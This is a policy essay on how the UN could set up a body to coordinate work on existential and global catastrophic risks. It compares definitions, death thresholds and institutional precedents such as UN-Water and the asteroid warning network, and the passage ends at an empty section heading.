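# Designing an International Coordination Body for Existential Risk

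## How the United Nations divides responsibility for the gravest risks

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Researchers dispute the exact wording, but they usually include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change, advanced artificial intelligence and a large asteroid impact. Global catastrophic risk is a wider category that also includes very large worldwide losses, often set at 10% or more of the world's population, from which humanity might still recover. A hazard is the event or process that does the damage, such as a pathogen or an asteroid.

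Most of these hazards cross borders, and states deal with many of them through the United Nations. The World Health Organization (WHO) tracks disease outbreaks, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and a secretariat in Bonn supports the climate negotiations. No UN body is responsible for existential risk as a whole. One possible remedy is a small coordinating body that would define the subject, pool knowledge about it and advise the organisations that already do the work. The UN is more loosely structured than its name suggests, and whether the new body could do any of this depends on that structure.

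### Five kinds of body

In a 2025 report on mandates (the tasks and powers that member states give a body in a resolution or treaty), the United Nations uses "United Nations system" to mean the UN itself together with the specialised agencies and related organisations. The UN itself has six principal organs, of which the most important here are the General Assembly, where every member state has a vote; the Security Council, which deals with war and peace; the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC); and the Secretariat, the staff who work under the Secretary-General.

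These bodies are funded by assessed and voluntary contributions. Assessed contributions are compulsory, and each state's share depends on its capacity to pay. Voluntary contributions are donations. *Inside the finances of the United Nations*, from the development news outlet Devex, explains that a donor can earmark them for a particular recipient, sector or theme. The table shows how the main kinds of body differ.

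| Kind of body | Example | Who creates it | Who pays | Who directs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretariat office | Office for Disarmament Affairs | General Assembly or Secretary-General | All member states, through the assessed budget, plus donors | Secretary-General, within the Assembly's mandates |
| Fund or programme | UN Environment Programme (UNEP) | General Assembly | Mainly donors | A governing body of states; the Secretary-General usually chooses the head |
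| Specialised agency | WHO | States, by a separate agreement | Its members, through assessed contributions, plus donors | Its own assembly of member states |
| Treaty secretariat | Climate convention secretariat (UNFCCC) | The parties to the treaty | The parties, plus donors | The conference of the parties |
| Inter-agency mechanism | UN-Water | The agencies, through a joint committee | Participating agencies and donors | Participating agencies, by agreement |

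Some bodies do not fit neatly into any row. The IAEA is a "related organisation" with its own statute and member states, but it is not a specialised agency. The UN University in Tokyo, founded by the General Assembly, is a research body whose mandate, as the United Nations quotes it, includes problems of "human survival, development and welfare".

Even WHO, which can charge its members dues, relies mostly on voluntary contributions, and CEB's *Statistical report of the United Nations System Chief Executives Board for Coordination* notes that donors usually earmark such contributions. The German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung argues that separate budgets and many trust funds make it easy for member states to pay for their own priorities and neglect other responsibilities.

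Critics who call an agency siloed mostly mean that it works within its own mandate, budget and constituency and exchanges little with others whose work bears on the same problem. Agencies behave this way because of their incentives. At WHO, for example, health ministries send the delegates to the assembly and health donors fund the programmes, so they all have little reason to reward staff for time spent on asteroid risks.

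States also rarely clear out old mandates, so a new one on existential risk would be added to a large existing stock. UN News (2026) counts more than 40,000 resolutions, decisions and presidential statements from the key UN bodies since 1946, with duplication, overlap and few mechanisms for review.

### What the Secretary-General can order

The Secretary-General runs the Secretariat but not WHO, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) or the World Meteorological Organization, because these specialised agencies are established by their own intergovernmental agreements (UN Charter, Chapter IX, Article 57). Article 58 provides that the UN "shall make recommendations" for coordinating their policies and activities. An agency head who receives such a recommendation still answers to the agency's own members, who may want something else.

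The same limit applies whenever a Secretary-General attempts reform. António Guterres said in 2025 that he wanted UN entities to "work together as one", and he created a team to push through a set of reforms called UN80. allAfrica reported that October that the team could act unilaterally only where he had the authority, and that everything else had to go to the intergovernmental bodies.

The Secretary-General chairs the Chief Executives Board (CEB), where the heads of UN organisations coordinate their work. CEB's *Coordination with other UN Mechanisms* traces the Board to 1946, when ECOSOC asked for a standing committee of the agencies' administrative officers. According to CEB's *FAQ*, it now has 31 members: the UN, 12 funds and programmes, 15 specialised agencies and 3 related organisations. The heads meet twice a year, without deputies. CEB describes its job as drawing a decentralised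 system into "a cohesive and functioning whole" while ensuring that members keep their independent mandates. These two aims are in tension, and the Board cannot impose a decision when they conflict.

Most of the programme work happens one level below the Board, in the High-level Committee on Programmes, where senior staff from the member organisations can take decisions for their chiefs. Under CEB's *Terms of Reference for the High-Level Committee on Programmes*, updated in 2021, the committee keeps the system's policies coherent in response to mandates from states and scans for emerging issues that need a system-wide response. On those issues it can develop common strategies, share knowledge and advise the Board on what deserves its attention. It can also choose one organisation to lead on a theme. The committee must act within the members' founding instruments, so it cannot enlarge an agency's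 mandate or move money between budgets.

The UN's High-level Committee on Programmes can create new coordination mechanisms. At a meeting in September 2003, it set up UN-Water to follow up what states had decided on water at the 2002 World Summit on Sustainable Development, and asked the new mechanism to draft its own terms of reference. The committee also created UN-Oceans and UN-Energy, according to CEB's *High-level Committee on Programmes (HLCP)*. UN-Water is a useful precedent for a body on existential risk because it needed no new treaty or agency. But it had a set of intergovernmental decisions to follow up, and a mechanism for existential risk would need a comparable basis.

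Several bodies relevant to the gravest risks are also not among the Board's 31 members. CEB's *Board Members* lists the climate convention secretariat and the UN University only among the bodies whose heads may attend at the chair's invitation. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and the preparatory commission for the nuclear test-ban treaty are not members either.

### Rhodes and Kemp's map

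Rhodes and Kemp (2024), in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, asked who governs what across the whole range of these risks. They wrote the study in 2019 for the Global Challenges Foundation, while they were researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and it was republished in 2024.

They mapped the "regime complex", meaning all the institutions that address the same international problem, for each of eight hazards: AI; asteroid impact; pandemics together with biological and chemical warfare; climate change; solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight); nuclear warfare; super-volcanic eruptions; and unknown risks. Each map includes treaties and intergovernmental organisations, and also expert networks and civil society, because little else addresses some of the hazards. For each hazard, they then recorded what existing arrangements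 cover, where the gaps are and which issues need attention. They analysed inequality and ecological collapse in a similar way, as drivers, meaning conditions that leave societies more exposed.

The maps are representative rather than exhaustive, and Rhodes and Kemp judged the sizes of the gaps themselves. They also acknowledge that they do not know how to compare gaps across hazards to rank them. So the study is good evidence of which institutions existed in 2019 and what they were for, but weaker evidence of how much danger any given gap adds.

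Rhodes and Kemp's main finding is that responsibility is fragmented, with memberships and mandates that differ both within and between hazards. For example, the OPCW, which oversees the chemical weapons convention, had about 500 staff, an annual budget of around €70 million and a system of inspections, while the biological weapons convention had a support unit of three people and no means of verification. Rhodes and Kemp also found "no central body empowered to coordinate responses" to global catastrophic risks or to foresee them.

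The study does not quite support the case for a central body. Climate change is among the best-covered hazards, with a framework convention, the Paris Agreement, a scientific panel and dedicated funds, yet Rhodes and Kemp judged that these were failing to prevent dangerous warming. Their best example of success is the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. They credit its enforcement mechanism and its restrictions on trade with states outside the treaty, neither of which a coordinating body could supply. UNEP already coordinates the UN's environmental agreements and, they say, has often struggled to do so for lack of resources. They also warn that existing bodies are short of money and that each additional forum makes it harder for poorer states to take part. The benefits of a coordinator would have to outweigh these drawbacks.

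### Nuclear war, asteroids and volcanoes

Three of the hazards show how uneven the map is.

More international instruments address nuclear war than any of the other gravest risks. They include treaties against proliferation and testing, regional agreements that create nuclear-weapon-free zones, a treaty that prohibits the weapons outright, and bilateral deals, mainly between the United States and Russia. The Security Council, the General Assembly, the Conference on Disarmament and the IAEA all have a role. Nearly all of this work is meant to prevent nuclear war. Some instruments lack nuclear-armed members or have yet to enter into force, and Rhodes and Kemp judged that arsenals remained large enough to risk a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests collapse worldwide. They found very little provision for the aftermath of a large nuclear war. The IAEA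 has conventions and emergency networks for nuclear accidents, but nobody knows whether these could handle a war.

A small technical network handles asteroid risk and appears to work. Scientists in national space agencies, many with NASA funding, find and track asteroids and study how to deflect them. The International Asteroid Warning Network and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group connect that work to the UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, which sends its recommendations to the General Assembly. The participants share data openly. The work might not continue if a major partner left, which is partly why the UN's Office for Outer Space Affairs became the advisory group's permanent secretariat. Of the UN's arrangements for the gravest risks, this is the closest to a light coordinating body, and it benefits from a narrow problem, few participants, and little money or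 prestige to fight over.

No global organisation has a mandate for super-volcanic eruptions. A scholarly association links 80 observatories in 33 countries, and nine advisory centres warn airlines about ash. There is no standard international system of alert levels, some volcanoes lack adequate monitoring, and the main shared database lets contributors withhold new data for two years. UNESCO's geohazards programme mentions super-eruptions as a threat to humankind, but Rhodes and Kemp could find no work on them within it. By the estimates they use, such eruptions happen about once in 17,000 years and globally catastrophic asteroid impacts once in several hundred thousand, yet the arrangements for asteroids are much more developed. Part of the reason must be that engineers can hope to deflect an asteroid, while nobody can stop an eruption. But that is a reason to prepare more for eruptions,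 since nothing else can be done about them.

A large asteroid, a super-eruption and a nuclear war could each darken the sky, cool the planet and wreck food production. Rhodes and Kemp point out this similarity, which no single regime is in a position to see. They found that preparedness for all three would fall mostly to the general arrangements for disasters, namely the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the Sendai Framework, a non-binding plan for 2015–2030. Both concentrate on natural hazards below the catastrophic scale. So three sets of specialists leave the same problem, feeding people through a global harvest failure, to an office with a doubtful mandate for it. This is stronger evidence for some cross-agency function than the general complaint about fragmentation, because it identifies work that would serve several regimes at once.

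The map describes 2019, before Covid-19 and most of the present diplomacy on AI, so its entries on pandemics and AI are out of date. The UN has since made some progress on foresight. Rhodes and Kemp noted that the Chief Executives Board was exploring whether to build strategic foresight into its work, and the programme committee's 2021 terms of reference make scanning for emerging issues one of its two functions. This only partly fills the gap, because the function covers programme issues of every kind and the terms do not mention catastrophic or existential risk.

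### Which tasks lack an owner

Rhodes and Kemp close with five suggestions. Three concern research or new law: finding instruments that address several risks together, studying how drivers and hazards interact, and exploring "tail risk treaties", under which states would step up action quickly once warning signs appeared. The other two concern the UN directly. They want more work on its capacity for foresight and oversight, and a closer look at conflicts between areas of governance. To deal with these conflicts, they raise the idea of a coordination body for the whole UN system, which "could be a useful resource" if action on one risk can make another worse. Solar geoengineering is an obvious candidate for such a conflict, since it is a proposed remedy for warming and is also on their list of hazards. But they do not work through a case or offer a design for the body.

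That leaves three tasks a small body might take on, and they are not equally vacant.

No one at the UN is responsible for deciding which risks count as existential or for setting a common basis for comparing them. The disaster-risk office does keep a glossary of natural hazards, to which the asteroid network was preparing to contribute in 2019, so the UN has a place to collect technical definitions.

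Several bodies are each partly responsible for pooling knowledge. The asteroid and disease networks do it for their own hazards, the programme committee has a general duty to share knowledge, and the UN University's mandate includes human survival. Rhodes and Kemp found no established means of combining foresight work from different countries and sectors, or of preparing for a consequence that several hazards share.

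The programme committee is responsible on paper for advising the Board on emerging issues, and the Board brings together most of the agency heads whose decisions matter. But the Board has no standing source of advice on existential risk, and several of the relevant treaty bodies can attend only if the chair invites them. A new body would therefore find no existing committee working on definition, but it would have to work through or around existing committees on the other two tasks.

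## Defining existential risk in a mandate

Most UN mandates name a hazard or a field of work. WHO responds to outbreaks of every size, and the Biological Weapons Convention covers small attacks as well as large ones. "Existential risk" instead refers to an outcome that many different hazards could cause. A mandate on existential risk would therefore overlap with the mandates of several agencies, and the definition would determine how many. A body that dealt only with human extinction could be a few people working with a few agencies. A body that dealt with any event that might kill a tenth of humanity would need contacts in weapons control, health, climate, food and disaster relief, and would have to deal with the disputes in each field.

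### Extinction, lost potential and collapse

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) quotes two versions of his definition. The 2002 version covers outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The 2013 version covers premature extinction and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Under both versions, humanity could survive and still suffer an existential catastrophe. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) gives a long-lasting global dictatorship as an example of an outcome that researchers now put in the same category as extinction.

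Rhodes and Kemp count as existential any risk with plausible pathways to extinction or to "the drastic and permanent curtailment of societal progress". They add that global collapse could serve as the lower bound, because nobody knows how a collapse would unfold in a world that still had weapons of mass destruction. This addition matters in practice because Bostrom's definition requires permanence, which nobody could establish in advance. With collapse as the lower bound, a hazard can qualify even if the survivors might eventually recover.

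The closest thing to a UN definition comes from *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a report for the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and the International Science Council, a body of science academies and associations. The report defines existential risks as events that could, directly or indirectly, cause human extinction or "the irreversible collapse of society worldwide". This definition leaves out humanity's potential, which should make it easier for governments to accept, but the word "irreversible" raises the problem of permanence again.

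In an assessment by the US research organisation RAND, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) use "existential" more narrowly, to mean human extinction alone, and classify lesser setbacks to civilisation as global catastrophic risks.

Sundaram and Mani (2025) reviewed this literature for UNDRR and the Science Council in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*. They conclude that no definition is settled or universal, although researchers share a common-sense idea of the scale involved. They adopt almost the same wording as the 2023 report, but this is weak evidence of a consensus because they helped write that report and their review was commissioned to inform it.

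### How many deaths make a global catastrophe

Rhodes and Kemp use a threshold for global catastrophic risk of 10% of the world's population killed, or about 800 million deaths today. Sundaram and Mani trace the figure to a 2016 publication of the Global Challenges Foundation. They call it arbitrary, but researchers often use it as shorthand for the scale they have in mind.

The threshold strongly affects which disasters qualify. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković once proposed 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars in losses. Covid-19 would meet that threshold on the higher estimates, which run to 20 million deaths. It falls far short of a threshold of 10% of the population, as does the 1918 influenza, which killed at most about 100 million people, or 5.4% of humanity. In 2022 a team that included Luke Kemp proposed 25%, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, to separate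 unprecedented catastrophes from ones like the Black Death.

A body that used the 10-million threshold would spend much of its time on events that WHO and the relief agencies already handle. If it used either percentage threshold instead, it would have almost no past cases to study and would have to learn from smaller disasters.

The threshold also needs a time limit. Stauffer and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that the 10% definition lacks one. They cite an estimated 4.95 million deaths associated with drug-resistant bacteria in 2019. At that rate the total would reach 800 million in about 160 years, so a mandate without a time limit would eventually cover drug resistance and many ordinary causes of death. Under a ten-year limit, annual deaths would have to rise about sixteenfold before drug resistance qualified. But a ten-year limit might also exclude extreme warming, whose victims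 would probably die over several decades, and many governments would object to that.

### The 2023 search for hazards that can escalate

UNDRR and the Science Council had already catalogued 302 hazards, from floods to pesticides. Stauffer and colleagues studied which of these could escalate into a global or existential catastrophe when they affected vulnerable and exposed populations. They reviewed publications that explicitly mention either kind of catastrophe, then surveyed specialists from expert groups linked to UNDRR and used 254 responses. They also held two online consultations, one in September 2022 to challenge the approach and one in March 2023 to discuss the results.

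The authors selected the hazards on which respondents agreed most and dropped any hazard with fewer than five responses. All 26 people who gave a view on international armed conflict thought it could escalate. Respondents were almost evenly divided on flash floods, with 38 thinking they could escalate and 39 thinking they could not.

Ten hazards came out on top:

- volcanic gases and aerosols
- deadly pandemics
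- antimicrobial resistance
- harmful algal blooms
- nuclear agents and nuclear winter
- radiation agents
- infrastructure disruption
- hazards related to internet-connected devices
- international armed conflict
- environmental degradation from conflict

Respondents also pointed out that the catalogue lacked climate change and artificial intelligence. The authors added both as drivers that can create or amplify other hazards.

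This is an odd list for a body concerned with human survival. It includes algal blooms, which kill fish and poison seafood, but not asteroids, although the catalogue contains near-Earth objects. The method probably explains some of this. Agreement measures how confident respondents were that a hazard could escalate, and is weak evidence of how many people it would kill. A hazard could also rank highly even if very few people gave an opinion on it. The survey is a reasonable way to find candidates that specialists in existential risk might overlook, but a mandate should not be settled by it.

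The paper then identifies ten characteristics that the escalating hazards tend to share, and these are more useful for that purpose. They include global reach, damage that cascades from one sector to another, and a scale that overwhelms existing capacity to respond. The paper argues that governments could organise around these characteristics and so be better prepared for hazards that nobody has listed yet.

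### Five cases

The table applies the definitions to five cases. The entries are interpretations of the wording, since none of these works classifies all five.

| Case | Bostrom | Rhodes and Kemp, with collapse as lower bound | 10% of population | 2023 list by Stauffer and colleagues | Bodies it brings in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war with severe cooling | Only if survivors could never rebuild | In | In | In | Security Council, Office for Disarmament Affairs, IAEA; FAO and UNDRR for the aftermath |
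| Engineered pandemic | In, if a pathogen could kill nearly everyone | In | In | In, under deadly pandemics | WHO, biological weapons support unit, FAO, World Organisation for Animal Health |
| Loss of control of AI | In, even if people survive | In, if the pathway is plausible | Only if it kills on that scale | Added as a driver | No clear lead; the International Telecommunication Union works on AI |
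| Extreme warming | Out, unless it causes a permanent collapse | In, if it could cause a global collapse | In, if the time limit is long enough | Added as a driver | Climate convention secretariat, UNEP, World Meteorological Organization, FAO |
| One-kilometre asteroid | Probably out | In, if lost harvests could cause collapse | In, if famine deaths count | Out | Outer space committee and office; FAO and UNDRR for the aftermath |

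An engineered pandemic is the easiest risk to include in the mandate. Nuclear war is harder to classify. Stauffer and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 5 billion people could starve in a nuclear winter, which would still leave about 3 billion alive. Under Bostrom's definition, the classification then depends on whether those survivors could rebuild, and no UN agency is equipped to determine that.

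Whether a mandate defines existential risk by lost potential or by deaths matters most for AI. If people survived but permanently lost control of their future, Bostrom would count it as an existential catastrophe, while a threshold of 10% of the population killed would exclude it. A body with only a death threshold would have to debate how many people AI could kill before it could discuss AI.

Extreme warming is hard to classify partly because people use "existential" to mean different things. Stauffer and colleagues note that much of the literature on existential risk leaves out climate change because the researchers do not consider it a direct threat to human survival. Kemp (2023) thinks that "Is climate change an existential threat?" is not a sensible question, and that the existing definitions do not help anyone assess catastrophic risk. But rising seas could end a small island nation,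 so its diplomats have good reason to call climate change existential. A mandate needs to specify that "existential risk" means a threat to humanity as a whole, or delegations will interpret the term differently.

Rhodes and Kemp put the threshold for an asteroid to cause global cooling at about one kilometre across. Most of the deaths would then probably be indirect, caused by failed harvests, as in a nuclear winter. FAO appears in four of the five rows, although its work on hazards mostly concerns pests and diseases of animals and plants. FAO and UNDRR have little reason to join if a definition leaves out deaths from hunger. The phrase "directly or indirectly" may therefore affect the body's membership more than the choice between 10% and 25%.

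The definition also affects which governments resist. Sundaram and Mani point out that the five nuclear-armed states recognised by the non-proliferation treaty are the permanent members of the Security Council, and that the Council has never enforced their obligation to disarm. These states would probably tolerate a body that studied how to feed people after a nuclear war more readily than one that commented on their arsenals. A mandate defined by consequences lets the body start by studying food supply, though it would still have to decide how much to say about prevention.

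### Starting without agreement

In *Our Common Agenda*, his 2021 report on the future of international cooperation, Guterres called for work to "better define and identify" extreme, catastrophic and existential risks (paragraph 98). But he said in the same paragraph that states could not wait for agreement on definitions before acting. Stauffer and colleagues present their report partly as a response to his call for better definitions.

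He has a practical reason to be impatient, since researchers have disagreed about the definition for more than twenty years. Useful work is possible in the meantime. Planning for an engineered pandemic makes sense under every definition in the table, as does most planning for nuclear war, so disagreement about whether asteroids qualify is no reason to delay either.

Starting work before agreeing on a definition has drawbacks. If one agency studies events that kill 10 million people and another studies events that kill 2 billion, nobody can combine their results. A provisional definition can also become permanent, because states seldom revise old mandates. The sensible course is to adopt a working definition with a fixed review date.

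### Whose values, and whose security

Cremer and Kemp object that Bostrom's definition assumes a particular moral philosophy, which they divide into three parts. Transhumanism is the view that it would be valuable for humans to become, or give way to, technologically enhanced beings. Total utilitarianism is the view that we should maximise total well-being, which favours a future with enormous numbers of happy people. Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the distant future should sometimes outweigh the interests of people alive today.

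These views shape what counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom's 2013 paper lists four kinds:

1. extinction before humanity reaches "technological maturity", meaning roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature
2. permanent failure to reach technological maturity
3. reaching it in an irredeemably flawed way
4. reaching it and then being ruined before fulfilling humanity's potential

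Cremer and Kemp point out that, under the second kind of definition, it would be an existential catastrophe if people lived sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress.

They argue that few people share this outlook. In one survey they cite, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. The field is also geographically narrow. Jehn and colleagues examined 3,437 documents that mention existential or global catastrophic risk and found that most of the research came from the United States and Britain, and that a small group of authors wrote many of the articles. Sundaram and Mani found that authors in those two countries accounted for 64.8% of the publications they examined, compared with 3.4% for South America and 1.1% for Africa. They searched only the English-language literature, so the true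 imbalance may be smaller.

A UN mandate can use the term "existential risk" without adopting the philosophy behind it. Stauffer and colleagues' definition mentions only extinction and irreversible collapse, and a government can oppose both without any view on posthumans. This answers most of the objection about values, but "collapse" still needs a benchmark. Sundaram and Mani quote a definition from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, that depends on whether survivors could rebuild "to current standards of living", and a poor country may reasonably ask whose standards those are.

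The objection about who decides is harder to answer. Cremer and Kemp concede that an unrepresentative view may still be correct, but a UN body needs consent as well as a correct definition. Even the 2023 report came partly from the field they criticise. Four of its seven authors worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk or the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, and the Simon Institute paid for the literature review and the survey. Cremer and Kemp recommend deliberative democratic processes and a greater variety of approaches. They also want researchers to separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethical question of whether extinction would be bad. A coordinating body could adopt that separation fairly easily.

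Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, worry about what governments would do with the label. They respond to the political scientist Nathan Sears, who in 2020 proposed "existential security" as a policy framework for human survival. Sears applied securitisation theory to humanity as a whole. The theory describes how leaders justify exceptional measures by presenting something valued as under existential threat.

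Hobson and Corry argue that when humanity is treated as a single endangered group, someone has to speak for it, and that powerful states have a long record of presenting their own interests as universal. Treating humanity this way can also hide that some people create far more risk than others, and some are far more exposed to it. They fear that existential security would become the practice of "a global security elite" within existing hierarchies. Their most dramatic example is Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" of 2019, which they think leads to planetary surveillance and pre-emptive policing. But they credit Sears with stating assumptions about security that others in the field had left implicit.

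A small advisory body with no power to give orders is unlikely to act as a security elite, but a government could still cite its findings to justify surveillance or a ban on some line of research. Replacing the word "security" with "risk" would not solve this, because risk is, as Hobson and Corry see it, the more expansive idea. A threat is usually direct and close, while a risk may be distant and uncertain, so precautions against risk have no natural stopping point. The mandate would do better to state that a finding of existential risk gives no one new powers. It could also require the body to report who produces each risk and who is most exposed to it.

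### Three ways to decide

States could vote on the list of risks. This would give the body the clearest authority, and agencies could hardly claim that outsiders had imposed the list on them. The US Congress made such a list in its 2022 Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which names pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and threats from emerging technologies. Sundaram and Mani remark that the criteria for this selection remain unclear. In the General Assembly, states would also negotiate the selection, and they could trade away a hazard that embarrassed one of them or add one that attracted funding. A new technology could then not be added until the next negotiation.

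An expert panel could instead draw up a list and revise it on a schedule. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* is the latest in a series of such reports. Regular revision makes it easier to add new hazards, but the categories still depend on who chooses them. Rhodes and Kemp took most of theirs from the foundation's 2018 edition, but merged two of its hazards and reclassified a third. Incentives could also bias the list. An official of the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs wrote the 2026 report's chapter on asteroids and is well qualified to do so, but if a place on the list brought money, every agency would have a reason to keep its own hazard there.

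The third option is a working definition with explicit tests. The UN already has experience with such tests. Under the International Health Regulations, states use a decision instrument to judge whether they must notify WHO of an event. The criteria include how unusual the event is and how far it might spread. WHO's Director-General, advised by a committee, then decides whether to declare an international emergency. Critics have called this process opaque, inconsistent and too "all or nothing".

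The asteroid warning network has a clearer rule: it acts when the chance of an impact exceeds 1%. Asteroid 2024 YR4, discovered in late 2024, passed that threshold. The network began informing governments and organising more observations, which had ruled out the danger by April 2025. The rule works well because astronomers can calculate an orbit. Most of the gravest risks can't be measured as precisely, so tests for them would look more like WHO's and would attract some of the same criticism.

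Even so, explicit tests are the best of the three, because they make disagreements specific. Sundaram and Mani describe a framework by Shahar Avin and colleagues (2018) that could supply the tests. Its three elements are a critical system that the hazard would damage, a mechanism that would spread the harm worldwide, and a failure of prevention or mitigation. In the case of a large asteroid, the food system fails, a dust cloud spreads the effects, and the world has no means of deflecting the asteroid. An algal bloom would probably not pass. Stauffer and colleagues describe the harm it does to fisheries and health, but don't explain how that harm could lead to hundreds of millions of deaths.

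The definition could cover extinction and global collapse, whether caused directly or indirectly, without requiring proof that a collapse would be permanent. A loss of 10% of the world's population within a stated period could be the first test, perhaps alongside one for global food shortage. States could vote once on the definition and the tests, then leave an expert panel to apply them on a schedule and publish its reasons, including any dissent.

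These tests could miss loss of control of AI, because people might lose control without any great loss of life or failure of the food supply. To include it, the mandate would need a separate test for a permanent loss of human control. States should vote on whether to add that test, since it would reopen Bostrom's question of what future humanity ought to have.

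## A dedicated office or shared responsibility

The case for a dedicated body, meaning an organisation whose main task is existential risk, rests on three premises: the gravest risks cross the mandates of several agencies, urgent crises draw attention away from rare ones, and nobody at the UN monitors existential risk as a whole. The alternative is shared responsibility, in which each agency handles existential risk within its own field, without a new body. The case for this is that the agencies already have the expertise and legal powers, that new bodies add bureaucracy and costs, and that a weak office might lead everyone else to stop caring.

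If all three premises are true, somebody should have the job, but a dedicated body could still be a mistake. A new office is the right answer only if it would do the job better than an existing agency or committee with the same staff and instructions.

### Risks that cross mandates

A single hazard, such as an engineered pandemic, can involve many organisations. The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), a report funded by Finland's foreign ministry, describes the main ones. The UN Secretary-General may investigate the use of biological weapons. States must notify WHO of serious outbreaks, whatever their origin. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have promised to help any party endangered by a violation of the treaty. The World Organisation for Animal Health has a role because 80% of the agents that terrorists might use come from animals. FAO advises states on animal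 disease, and Interpol connects their police forces.

Suppose an unfamiliar pathogen appears in several cities at once. Health officials and police would have to work together from the first day, because the right response depends partly on whether the cause was an attack, a laboratory accident or nature. WHO could act immediately, but the promise of help under the Biological Weapons Convention takes effect only if the Security Council decides that a violation has endangered the affected country, and any permanent member could veto that decision. These organisations also cannot easily work in each other's fields. The Global Priorities Project notes that linking public health with security was politically controversial in the International Health Regulations.

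This is a good reason for those six to plan together, but a weaker reason to create an office that also covers asteroids and nuclear war. The case for that office would have to rest on problems that several hazards share, and the clearest example is feeding people after a global harvest failure. The European Leadership Network's policy handbook *How to save the world* (2025) argues more broadly that the risks are interconnected and need a systemic international approach.

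Some policymakers' views also support treating the risks together. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed people who worked for the British government, the US Congress, the UN and the European Commission, and people from civil society and business. They concluded that there is value in thinking of catastrophic risk as "a unified challenge". But scepticism was one of the four main themes in the interviews, and the study concerned emerging technologies, so it is weak evidence on whether specialists in volcanoes or nuclear weapons would gain from a common office.

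Many people repeat the claim that governance is fragmented, but they often rely on the same evidence. A 2024 brief for T20 Brasil, a forum of think tanks that advises the G20, calls the governance of catastrophic risk "fragmented and inadequate" and cites Rhodes and Kemp's map in support, so the brief should not count as a separate finding.

### Urgent crises and rare ones

In *200 Leaders Call for New UN Office to Coordinate Global Research* (2021), Jerome Glenn, head of the futurist organisation The Millennium Project, complains that immediate crises "always seem to overrule the long-term concerns". He concludes that the UN needs an office that works only on human extinction and how to prevent it.

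Pandemic planning before Covid-19 supports his complaint. The Global Priorities Project found that WHO, FAO, Interpol and the animal health organisation all ran exercises or helped states to run them. Most of the plans dealt with natural outbreaks at a national or regional level. Plans for deliberate attacks mostly assumed known pathogens, such as plague and smallpox, rather than ones engineered to defeat the usual countermeasures. These agencies had the right mandates but still neglected the most extreme risks they covered.

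A more recent example comes from the UN Secretary-General. According to IISD's *Inaugural Report Identifies AI, Frontier Tech as Top Risks in 2025-2031*, after the first UN Global Risk Report he promised to finalise procedures for responding to complex global shocks, publish a second report by December 2026 and immediately create a task team on misinformation and disinformation. These are serious problems, but UN staff also deal with them daily.

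The Global Priorities Project offers several explanations for this neglect. A country that reduces an existential risk pays the full cost and gets a small part of the benefit, so each country has a reason to wait for others to act. Most of the people who would benefit have not been born and cannot vote. People also tend to overlook how large a problem is. In a 1992 study, researchers asked three groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, and the average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

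These explanations are convincing, but if states underinvest because the benefits go to other countries and later generations, they will probably underinvest in a new office too. The office can still protect the time of a few people. A reserved post in an existing agency could do the same, but only if managers could not reassign the person in an emergency, as they can in most agencies.

### Counting mentions in UN documents

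The easiest premise to test is that nobody watches existential risk as a category. In *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, Boyd and Wilson (2020) counted 97 mentions of existential risks in UN Digital Library documents, of which 67 (69%) concerned nuclear war. That left 30 for all other hazards and for existential risk as a category. They took this to mean that the UN was paying too little attention to these threats.

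The archive is very large, so 97 mentions suggest that diplomats and officials rarely thought in terms of existential risk. The count is much weaker evidence of how much they worked on such risks. An official at WHO can prepare for a pandemic that might kill a billion people without ever calling it existential, and a search for "existential risk" could easily miss that work.

How often a hazard is mentioned is also a poor guide to how well the UN deals with it. Asteroids share the remaining 30 mentions with everything else, yet the asteroid network appears to work.

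Boyd and Wilson recommend that member states urgently press for UN action on threats such as AI, synthetic biology, geoengineering and supervolcanic eruptions, similar to the existing efforts on nuclear war and near-Earth objects. Each of those efforts deals with a single hazard. Someone could therefore accept the finding and the recommendation but ask for a volcano network and a treaty on synthetic biology instead of a central office.

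The UN has also changed since 2020. The 2023 report by Stauffer and colleagues for its disaster-risk office addressed existential risk by name. The *UN Global Risk Report* used 2024 survey data from people in government, business, civil society and academia on which risks matter most and which ones multilateral institutions are least prepared for.

Eleven risks emerged from the results, including AI, a new pandemic and biorisks, but also large-scale pollution, shortages of natural resources and mass movements of people. Nuclear war is absent, although it dominated the documents that Boyd and Wilson examined. It may be absent because respondents thought institutions were better prepared for it.

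The UN now periodically surveys opinion about global risks, but the survey covers risks of many sizes and does not monitor the few that could end civilisation. Nobody at the UN still has a standing duty to follow those few between reports, or to notice when the agencies' plans leave something out.

### The 2017 proposal for a UN office

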